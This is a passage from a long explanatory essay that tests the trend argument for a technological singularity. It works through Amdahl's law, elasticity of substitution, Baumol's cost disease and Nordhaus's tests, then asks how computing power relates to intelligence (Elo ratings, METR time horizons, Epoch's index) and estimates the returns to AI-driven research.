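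Drug research became less productive per dollar for about sixty years, even though it drew on some of the fastest exponential improvements in science. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Meanwhile, chemists could make and test far more compounds, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Scannell's explanations include stricter regulators and the need for a new drug to improve on all the good old ones, many of which are now cheap. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010.

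### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, gave an argument that shows how much a flat part holds back the whole. Suppose that a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was. The job used to take one unit of time and now takes (1 − p) + p/s, so it runs faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If 90 percent of a job becomes 1,024 times faster, the new time is 0.1 + 0.0009 of the original, so the whole job is 9.9 times faster. Even if that 90 percent took no time, the job would be only 10 times faster. The table gives the overall speed-up for other cases.

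| Speed-up of the fast part | Fast part is 50% of the job | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 32 | 1.9 | 7.8 | 24 |
| 1,024 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 91 |
| 1,048,576 | 2.0 | 10 | 100 |

In the last column, the first doubling of the fast part's speed almost doubles the speed of the whole, so someone who watched only the total would not suspect a limit. If s grows exponentially, S follows exactly the logistic curve of the previous section, with a ceiling of 1/(1 − p). Here we can calculate the ceiling without fitting a curve, by timing the parts of the job today to find p, as long as we know which parts will stay slow.

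Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good example. The company and its government partners settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the eleven months in between. Designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the project by less than 1 percent.

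Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected in 1988 that people with faster machines take on bigger jobs. Weather forecasters, for example, use a faster machine to run forecasts on a finer grid. Suppose that one hour on the fast machine consists of 10 percent slow work and 90 percent fast work, and that the fast part runs 1,024 times faster than on the old machine. In that hour the fast machine does as much as the old one did in 0.1 + 0.9 × 1,024 hours, or about 922. Amdahl's figure of 9.9 and Gustafson's of 922 are both correct. They differ because Gustafson lets people do vastly more of the fast work without any more of the slow work. A forecaster can do this, but a drug company can't if every additional compound needs its own trial.

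### When one input can replace another

Economists describe this difference with σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Let X be an input that grows, Z one that doesn't, and Y the output. If both have equal weight, the standard formula is

Y = (½·X^ρ + ½·Z^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1. With Z fixed at 1, the formula becomes Y = 2X/(X + 1), which approaches 2 as X grows but never reaches it. This is Amdahl's law again, with half the job in each part. For any σ below 1, a fixed input caps the output, here at 2^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 1, the formula becomes Y = √X, so output has no cap but grows at only half the rate of X. Above 1, there is also no cap, and X can eventually account for nearly all the output.

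| σ | Output when X doubles | Output when X grows 1,024-fold | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | none |
| 1.25 | 1.43 | 98 | none |
| 2 | 1.46 | 272 | none |

A σ below 1 does not by itself rule out a singularity in the loose sense. At σ = 0.9 the cap is 512 times the starting level, which leaves room for enormous change, while at σ = 0.5 it is only twice the starting level. For most practical purposes, the height of the cap matters more than whether one exists, though both sides of the debate often treat σ = 1 as the dividing line.

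It is hard to estimate σ from output after the first doubling of X, because output is then between 1.33 and 1.46 for every σ in the table. The division of income between the inputs is more informative. If each input earns what it adds to output, X's share of income starts at 50 percent. At σ = 0.5, it falls to 33 percent after one doubling and 0.1 percent after ten. At σ = 2, it rises to 59 percent after one doubling and 97 percent after ten. When an input becomes abundant and its share falls, something else is limiting output.

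If the slow input grows by, say, 2 percent a year instead of staying fixed, output has no fixed cap, but with σ below 1 output growth eventually falls to 2 percent too, however fast the other inputs grow. Kurzweil's list of other exponentials therefore doesn't establish the third premise.

### Weak links in the economy

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the best-known effect of slow-growing inputs. A string quartet still takes four musicians as long to play as it did in Beethoven's time. As other industries become more productive, their wages rise, and orchestras have to pay more to keep their players. Concerts, teaching and nursing therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

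It also shifts workers into the slow industries. Suppose that people always want one service with each manufactured good, and that half of all workers start in factories and half in services. Factory productivity doubles every decade, while service productivity stays constant. The share of workers in factories then falls to a third after one decade, a fifth after two and a ninth after three. Because factories improve so fast, they become a smaller part of the economy, and growth depends increasingly on services.

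Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They concluded that growth may be limited by whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, output requires many tasks, σ between the tasks is below 1, and machines gradually take over tasks from people, who move to the tasks that remain. If σ is 0.5 and machines are plentiful, halving the share of tasks that people do makes output four times as large, because half as many tasks limit output and each of them gets twice as many workers.

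This explains how automation can continue for a very long time without speeding up growth. If machines take over a fraction θ of the remaining tasks every year, output per person eventually grows at the constant rate θ/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, taking over 1 percent of them a year gives growth of 2 percent, close to the long-run US rate. For growth to speed up, machines have to take over the remaining tasks at a faster rate. If they take over all of them, people no longer limit output. The model therefore does not rule out a singularity. In the model, the last few percent of tasks matter far more than the first 90 percent. At σ = 0.5, going from 90 to 99 percent automation raises the limit on output a hundredfold.

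Charles Jones draws a similar conclusion in a later paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers already invert matrices extremely fast, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks, which he calls "weak links", so the large gains will be delayed.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to American data. They find that, on a given task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. On this view, the main benefit of automation is that it moves work from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, reports that automation accounts for around half of past growth. The numbers are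 still preliminary. The February abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) gave a gap of at least 5 points, using a slightly different comparison, and the March version lowered this to at least 3.

The model's forecasts vary just as widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) discusses the fastest scenario, in which AI makes machines improve at the pace of Moore's law everywhere and economic growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. Even 13 percent growth would double output every five or six years, which no large economy has sustained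 for long. So the forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines take over tasks, and we can't determine that from the history of automation before AI.

They also depend on σ, which Jones and Tonetti assume is below 1. Software makes up about 2 percent of American output. With σ at 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. With σ at 0.9, it would raise output by 20 percent. Both figures apply only if software keeps doing just what it does now. If it also took over accounting, teaching and design, its weight in the formula would rise, and much of the dispute is about how much.

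Income shares give some evidence about σ, but it's ambiguous. Computers have become vastly cheaper and more powerful since 1985, yet information technology has stayed between roughly 3 and 4.5 percent of the American economy. Its share should have grown enormously if σ were well above 1, or collapsed if σ were well below 1 and nothing else had changed. A σ close to 1 would explain the steady share. So would a low σ combined with a constant stream of new uses for computers, which is Jones and Tonetti's interpretation. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts if the new uses run out or start to arrive much faster.

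### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus, whose measurements of computing power supported part of Kurzweil's record, tested for an economic singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defines it as a sharp acceleration of economic growth, which he argues depends on whether information can replace the ordinary inputs to production. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, describes Nordhaus's standard simulation, in which labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective every year, and σ between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, capital earns a growing share of income, so its improvement adds more to growth each year, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation stays constant.

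The model makes six predictions about what an economy on this path should look like, and Nordhaus compared them with mostly American data.

| An approaching singularity would mean | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | It slowed down |
| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed down |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Not outside computing |
| The capital stock grows relative to output | It did not |
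| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | It rose slowly |
| Information makes up more and more of the capital stock | It did, but slowly |

Four of the six trends moved away from a singularity. The other two moved toward one, but too slowly to reach it before 2100, according to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*. Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021, so all his data predate the current generation of AI systems.

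These tests are better than extending a curve of total output because they check the mechanism as well as the result. They are good evidence that falling computer prices had not started an economic acceleration by the 2010s. They are weaker evidence about the future, because the model holds σ constant. If machines learn to do work that only people could do before, information becomes a better substitute for labour, and the change needn't show up in wages or productivity beforehand. Dating the singularity by extending a slow rise in capital's share also assumes that the rise won't speed up, which is what is in dispute.

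### Bypassed and binding bottlenecks

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that forecasters give too much weight to obstacles. *The Bypass Principle*, an essay on his blog AI Prospects, argues that AI will often get around an obstacle instead of overcoming it. A company can split a programmer's job into parts and automate most of them, without waiting for an AI that can do the whole job. If an organisation resists change, a new competitor can replace it, since customers care only about what they receive. Drexler also gives the example of protein design, where difficulties held back molecular engineering for decades until AI methods got past them.

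Drexler writes that a production system that is 90 percent automated could multiply the effect of human effort by ten, so worrying about the other 10 percent would miss the point. Under Amdahl's law, ten is also the maximum gain if that 10 percent doesn't speed up. Drexler is right that a tenfold gain in most industries would transform an economy. But Kurzweil's singularity requires a billionfold increase in intelligence, and the remaining 10 percent is nearly the whole problem in getting there.

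Whether a flat parameter is a bottleneck depends on the task. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers put several processors on each chip and later built graphics chips with thousands of small ones. AI hardware kept improving quickly because training a neural network consists largely of multiplications that can run in parallel. Programs in which each step needs the result of the one before gained far less from the extra processors, so stalled clock speeds were a hard limit for them.

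One sign of a successful bypass is that the output people care about keeps growing at its old rate after the parameter goes flat. Air traffic has grown enormously since 1958, so aircraft speed didn't limit the number of passengers. But speed still limits travel time, and a flight from London to New York takes about as long as it did then. A video call can replace the flight for a business meeting, but not for delivering a transplant organ.

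A working substitute with measured drawbacks is better evidence that a bottleneck can be avoided than a list of possible alternatives. Training a neural network normally means keeping many intermediate results in memory. Engineers can instead discard most of them and compute them again when needed. Gholami and colleagues report that this cuts memory use by up to a factor of five while adding only 20 percent more computing, so a shortage of memory capacity isn't a serious limit. But a substitute can also work badly, as when designers use extra transistors in place of higher clock speed. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that, apart from gains in manufacturing, a processor's performance grows with the number of its transistors to the power 0.37. Doubling the transistors therefore adds only 29 percent, and 1,024 times as many make the processor only 13 times faster, so designers can't rely on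 this substitution for long.

A third kind of evidence is the share of total time or money that a suspected bottleneck takes up. As a binding bottleneck gets worse, that share grows, and people pay more and more to relieve it. Drug companies spend a large part of their research budgets on clinical trials, and faster sequencing did not shorten the time a patient has to take a drug before doctors can see whether it works. An experiment, where possible, is even more convincing. If a laboratory gives some of its teams twice as much of the resource suspected of being the bottleneck and they finish no sooner, the bottleneck is somewhere else.

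Without evidence of this kind, "someone will find a way around it" and "this will stop everything" are both guesses.

### How to look for flat parameters

To find bottlenecks, forecasters should start from the outcome and work backwards, listing every step that leads to it and what each step needs, because a list that starts from impressive trends will contain only impressive trends. The list should include inputs that rarely appear on technology charts, such as electricity, permits, the time experiments take, and the time one cycle of improvement takes. For each input, it should give the recent growth rate, including any years without a record, the share of total time or cost today, and how far other inputs can replace it, with the evidence.

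Here is how this works for a program that spends 90 percent of its time on arithmetic and 10 percent moving data in and out of memory. Using the rates that Gholami and colleagues measured, arithmetic becomes 3 times faster every two years and memory bandwidth 1.6 times. After n two-year periods, the program takes

0.9/3ⁿ + 0.1/1.6ⁿ

of its original time. After two years it runs 2.8 times faster, almost as if memory didn't matter. After seven years memory takes up half the time. After twenty years the program is about 1,080 times faster, although arithmetic is 59,000 times faster, and from then on its speed grows at almost exactly the rate of memory.

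If engineers stored the program's numbers so compactly that it had to move only an eighth as much data, it would be about 7,800 times faster after twenty years instead of 1,080, and memory would take up half the running time after about fourteen years instead of seven. But engineers can shrink the numbers only so far, and a one-time saving delays the bottleneck by a fixed number of years. To remove it for good, they would have to keep finding new savings as fast as the gap grows, which here is a factor of almost 1.9 every two years.

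## From a growing quantity to growing intelligence

Even if computing power keeps doubling and no slow input holds it back, the trend argument still needs its fourth premise, that the growing quantity determines machine intelligence. Kurzweil treats the two as roughly proportional, so that a billion times more computing means a billion times more intelligence. But if each doubling raised intelligence by 10 percent, the 30 or so doublings in a billionfold increase would make machines only about 17 times as intelligent.

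### A brain's worth of computing

Kurzweil connects computing power to intelligence by estimating the computing power of the human brain. In his 2001 essay he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, puts the figure at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ and says that several methods agree on it, but he takes this from Kurzweil's 2005 book, so it isn't independent support. The methods are counting neurons and their connections, scaling up simulations of tiny pieces of brain, and comparing speech-recognition programs with the part of the brain that processes sound.

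Other estimates, such as those in the range Kendiukhov cites, differ far more. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a brain would take 10¹⁸ operations per second if tracking when each neuron fires was enough, 10²² if the simulation also needed the electrical behaviour inside neurons, and 10²⁵ if it needed their chemistry too. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ was more likely than not enough to match what the brain does, with less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ was needed. The main disagreement is about which processes in the brain matter for thinking, and counting neurons more accurately won't resolve it.

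Computers have already passed the lower estimates of the brain's computing power. One Nvidia B200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI, and a server with eight of them comes close to Kurzweil's figure for a brain, although it costs far more than $1,000. That server can run GPT-2, a language model from 2019 whose text soon became incoherent, or a recent open model that writes working software. The hardware is the same, so the difference in ability comes from the program and its training. A chart of computing power can at best show when the hardware for a given program becomes affordable.

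### Faster thinking and better thinking

Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion with a thought experiment about people living in a simulated world. If their computer runs a thousand times faster, their thoughts and surroundings speed up together, and they notice nothing unless they look out at the real world, which seems to have slowed down. They live through a thousand years in one of ours, but none of them becomes more intelligent. Using the extra computing to add more people doesn't make any individual more intelligent either, though it might make the society as a whole more intelligent.

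The result changes if only the thinkers speed up. They have more time to consider each decision, so their decisions should improve. But they also receive less new information for each hour of thought, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. For example, a program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly won't play any better on a computer a million times faster. Hutter doubts that people are near any such limit in the real world, which is far richer than a board game. He also points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster.

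Hardware trends are much better evidence about speed than about quality. Speed alone could have enormous effects once machines can do the work of good researchers, at least in fields where thinking takes up most of the time. But it can't turn a poor researcher into a good one, and we can't predict from the hardware trend when machines will be good enough to make the speed valuable.

### What ten times the computing buys

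The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) expects many readers to find this claim implausible. He asks anyone who accepts it to explain what kind of intelligence they mean, and why more of it would give machines the powers predicted in singularity forecasts. He thinks exponential growth in hardware has brought linear growth in performance at best.

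He relies mainly on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, a study of five fields by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022). They collected records of systems' performance and computing use, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. On such a line, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to performance.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
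|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 days ahead | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil drilling at BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Chess illustrates why the gains require so much computing. If each player has 10 possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means evaluating a million. Each extra turn takes ten times as much computing. In weather forecasting, halving the size of the grid cells in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing.

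The evidence is much weaker for some fields than for others. Thompson and his co-authors read about 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures from only five, two of which describe DeepMind's AlphaFold and its redesigned successor. For oil, they planned to study four companies but ended up with one, BP. Its computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 points per tenfold increase would have raised its success rate by 228 percentage points. They also estimate that the increasing difficulty of drilling lowered the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the same 21 years. A success rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the estimate depends on two huge effects that largely cancel out. Because computing power grew over the same years that drilling became harder, the data can hardly separate the two effects.

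Chess has a milder version of this problem, because programmers improved their algorithms while the hardware improved. Fitting a line to such records therefore attributes some of the programmers' progress to computing. Thompson and colleagues attribute all but 12 percent of the variation to computing, yet they cite a finding that a modern chess program on an ordinary computer from 1994 would have played as well as the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue reached that level a few years later with massively more computing. In their defence, Thompson and colleagues point to engineers' experiments. For example, the American weather service can test what more computing would achieve by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Deep Blue's designers also estimated that each tenfold increase in speed added 200 rating points, which is close to the 242 in the study.

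Exponential growth in computing power can produce exponential growth in intelligence even if intelligence grows sublinearly, meaning less than proportionally, with computing. Thorstad goes too far when he concludes that computing would have to grow faster than exponentially. His conclusion is true if intelligence follows the logarithm of computing, because intelligence would then grow only linearly as computing grew exponentially. But if intelligence is proportional to computing raised to the power 0.1, and computing doubles every two years, intelligence still doubles every twenty. Which relation fits the chess data depends on the unit of chess skill.

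### Three curves for the same chess games

Chess players' Elo ratings predict their results. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected share of the points, with a draw counting as half, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

The odds, P/(1 − P), are therefore 10^(d/400), so every 400 points multiply them by ten. The ratings of the best programs have risen by about 50 points a year, according to *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a Princeton CITP blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Suppose a program improves at this rate and keeps playing an opponent that started as its equal and never improves.

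| Years | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating grows linearly, the odds double every 2.4 years, and the expected score levels off just below 100 percent. All three measures describe the same games, so someone could show steady progress, explosive progress or stagnation by choosing among them.

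The choice of unit also changes what the study of five fields implies. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points, which multiplies the odds by 10^(242/400), or about 4, so the odds are proportional to computing power raised to the power 0.6. Measured by these odds, chess skill still grows less than proportionally to computing power, as Thorstad says, but exponential growth in computing power produces exponential growth in skill.

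In an earlier post for Princeton CITP, Felten had used the straight-line growth of chess ratings as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Some readers replied that the rating is a logarithm. He agreed that a scale without the logarithm would make identical predictions, but defended Elo as the natural scale because chess officials adopted it long before this debate and because the US Chess Federation's player classes are each 200 points wide. Those reasons make Elo convenient for comparing human players, but they don't show that 200 points always represent the same amount of intelligence, or that a machine's effect on the world would grow in step with its rating.

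A change of unit can even create a singularity. For example, if a system stops making mistakes, its mean time between failures becomes infinite. Hutter describes a chess program whose intelligence I rises steadily to 1, which is perfect play. If intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity when the program reaches perfect play. He finds the original scale more plausible, since a program at 0.999 is almost as good as a perfect one.

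### Prices, indices and logarithms

Kurzweil's chart plots calculations per second per dollar. This ratio can rise because computers become faster or cheaper, and it doesn't show how much computing people buy. Thompson and colleagues found that designers increased their systems' computing power faster than hardware improved, by paying for more computing. The price matters a great deal in chess, where each gain of 242 points takes ten times the computing. Each time the price of computing falls tenfold, a team can gain 242 points without a bigger budget. If the price stops falling, the next 242 points cost ten times as much, and the 242 after that a hundred times as much.

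For some purposes, cost may be a better unit than any measure of intelligence. A commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, proposes tracking the cost of having AI do as much research as one person does in a year. If investment in AI lowered this cost fast enough, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically, however we define intelligence. The commenter concedes that this wouldn't show that machines will be orders of magnitude smarter than people, but it would show that they could do orders of magnitude more intellectual work, which may matter just as much.

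Indices of AI ability have no natural unit. The research organisation Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which works much like IQ. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version and scores 150 on the current one, because Epoch changed the scale. A system 10 points above GPT-5 is 7 percent higher on the current scale, but would be 20 percent higher if Epoch subtracted 100 from every score. So it makes no sense to ask whether the index grows exponentially.

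Even the distances between scores depend on an assumption, as Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Epoch assumes that a system's score on each benchmark follows an S-curve as its ability rises. A straight line cut off at both ends fits the data about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve, but it spaces the systems differently. The data show fairly reliably which of two systems is better, but not by how much.

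*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a LessWrong post, offers a reason to prefer a logarithmic scale. If we plot benchmark scores against the logarithm of computing power, the curves for different benchmarks are symmetrical and about equally wide, while on an ordinary scale they are lopsided and their widths vary enormously. The logarithm gives the simpler description, and the post adds that it corresponds well to IQ. But IQ points aren't a natural unit either. Test makers rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so nobody has measured whether the difference between 85 and 100 is as large as the difference between 130 and 145.

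### Minutes as a measure of difficulty

Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, first published a year later, is now the obvious candidate. It has a true zero and a familiar unit, and it has doubled every few months. But Lewis shows that it's hard to treat the horizon as proportional to ability. If it were proportional, METR's later figures of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6 would make this one update a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI.

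He also finds that the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the share of METR's tasks that a system completes. The horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percent of the tasks. His explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, so steady gains in ability produce exponential gains in minutes. This is plausible, but minutes could still be the better unit for some questions. An employer who pays by the hour may care more about the length of the tasks an AI can take over than about its ability in the abstract.

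METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. The statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from which systems had solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

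To check the curve, they fitted it to some groups of tasks and used it to predict the results on others. The curve did better than the straight line on all twelve measures, though for most individual systems the difference was within the margin of error. The estimates changed most for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some new estimates fell outside METR's 95 percent ranges.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They calculated an ability score for each system without using the time people take on tasks, and the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. So METR's chart may track ability on these tasks well, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. But they see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty should stay the same for tasks longer than METR's, which take people up to about 30 hours.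 If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be equally difficult for AI, the horizon would rise sharply with little improvement in ability. If difficulty instead rose steeply with task length, the horizon would seem to stall.

Changes in the tests can also look like changes in the rate of progress. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single quick actions, while most of the rest are longer projects. Lewis notes that the trend became steeper in 2024, about when the best systems had mastered the quick actions. If the longer tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would also have made the trend steeper. Epoch's index sped up at about the same time, but it gained many new reasoning benchmarks then, just as companies began training their systems to reason. Lewis considers this explanation of the index far from proven, but it means the two measures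 may not be independent evidence of an acceleration.

### When the relation is good enough

Deep Blue's designers could rely on a relation between computing speed and playing strength. They knew roughly how many Elo points a tenfold increase in speed would add, and why a deeper search led to better moves. They could also test each faster machine against strong players before building the next. Their goal was to beat Kasparov, which Deep Blue did in 1997, and anyone could check the result. They only needed to know which rating would be enough to win, so it didn't matter whether Elo was the natural unit of intelligence.

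A technological parameter can support the fourth premise only if it has a tested relation like this to the outcome, and that relation stays stable over the whole range of the extrapolation. The choice of unit then doesn't matter. Replacing the rating with the odds changes the formula but not the predicted date of the win. We must also be able to recognise the outcome when it happens. For this reason, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking specific milestones, along with what people are willing to pay for AI, instead of combining everything into one number.

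METR's horizon meets the condition for the kind of software tasks in its set, apart from the flat stretch, but it has not met it for work in general. Nguyen and Fithian report that when METR tried the method on tasks about understanding videos, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. They also report that other researchers found the same for a broad range of paid work. Forecasting that AI will soon do a month of any office job therefore means extending the relation to longer tasks and to other kinds of work.

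Kurzweil forecasts that a $1,000 computer in the mid-2040s would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second. That is five billion times his 2001 estimate for one brain and more than 40,000 times the combined speed of a million B200s. Any relation researchers find between computing power and intelligence in today's systems would have to hold all the way up to that speed.

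## Measuring whether AI progress feeds on itself

The fifth premise of the trend argument is that rising intelligence speeds up its own growth enough for a singularity. Some feedback already exists. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, had cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. Nobody knows whether the feedback is strong enough for a singularity. Finding out requires estimating a few coefficients.

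### From Jones's equation to the returns exponent

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

A′ = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, A′ is how fast it improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. As in the model Ord describes, λ measures duplicated effort and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 74 percent. If β is 0.6, a fixed team's percentage rate of progress falls by about a third every time A doubles.

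If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Jones argued that technology has grown exponentially only because the number of researchers has too.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research. If C is the computing power available to them and A is their computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour is L = C·A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

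A′ = δ·C^λ·A^λ·A^(1−β) = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, this gives a returns exponent of r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^β because ideas are harder to find, so growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

The next table compares a case on each side of r = 1. In both cases the first doubling takes a year.

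| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Second doubling | 0.87 years | 1.15 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.29 years | 3.5 years |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |

A ends up 1,024 times higher in both cases, so progress over the two decades would be remarkable even in the slower one. But the feedback sustains an acceleration only in the faster case.

Small changes in the assumptions can move r across the threshold. Research also needs physical labour and equipment, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds them to the equation. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending. If the physical inputs stay fixed, λ in the formula for r becomes 0.7λ, and r in the faster case above falls from 1.2 to 0.96.

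The equation also leaves out increases in the intelligence of AI systems. Ord points out that it describes an efficiency explosion, in which the same hardware runs a growing number of equally able AI researchers. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses separate coefficients for efficiency and capability. Greater efficiency increases the amount of AI research per unit of computing, while greater capability shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do. This is more realistic, but the added coefficient is even harder to measure.

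### What past research shows about r

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which compares research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy as a whole. For the whole economy, Bloom and his colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating Idea Production*, 2024). From 1948 to 2014 this rough number grew by 5.15 percent a year. Productivity, meaning the part of output that labour and capital don't explain, grew by 1.41 percent a year.

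When effort and technology both grow exponentially, Jones's equation requires λ times the growth rate of effort to equal β times the growth rate of technology. The ratio λ/β is therefore technology's growth rate divided by effort's, which here is 1.41/5.15, or 0.27. If β is positive, this ratio is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Bloom and his colleagues used a slightly different method, assumed that λ is 1, and found a β of about 3.1. This makes r about −1.1, far below the threshold of 1.

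They also found that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, which Thorstad cites as evidence against a singularity. Chip makers kept Moore's law going only by doing eighteen times as much research. But that increase works out to 6.7 percent a year, while transistor counts grew by about 35 percent a year. That makes λ/β about 5, and r about 1.8 if λ is 1. Although ideas became harder to find, each percentage increase in research effort still brought a much larger percentage increase in transistors. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point, that each improvement can take more work than the last while progress speeds up in calendar time.

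This doesn't mean that chips were close to a singularity, because doubling the transistor count isn't equivalent to doubling the number of chip designers. The ratio also depends on how we measure progress. If we tracked the square root of the transistor count, its growth rate and λ/β would both be half as high. The threshold of 1 is meaningful only if doubling A doubles the research workforce. Computational efficiency meets this condition when AI does the research, but transistor counts and national productivity don't.

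Erdil and his co-authors therefore also estimated λ/β for several kinds of software. The table shows their central estimates and 90 percent ranges. The first two ranges are approximations calculated from the standard errors.

| Field | Data on progress | λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | yearly, 1948–2014 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |
| Chess program Stockfish | 255 readings, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
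| Linear programming (optimisation) | one average, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | one average, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | one average, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | one average, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

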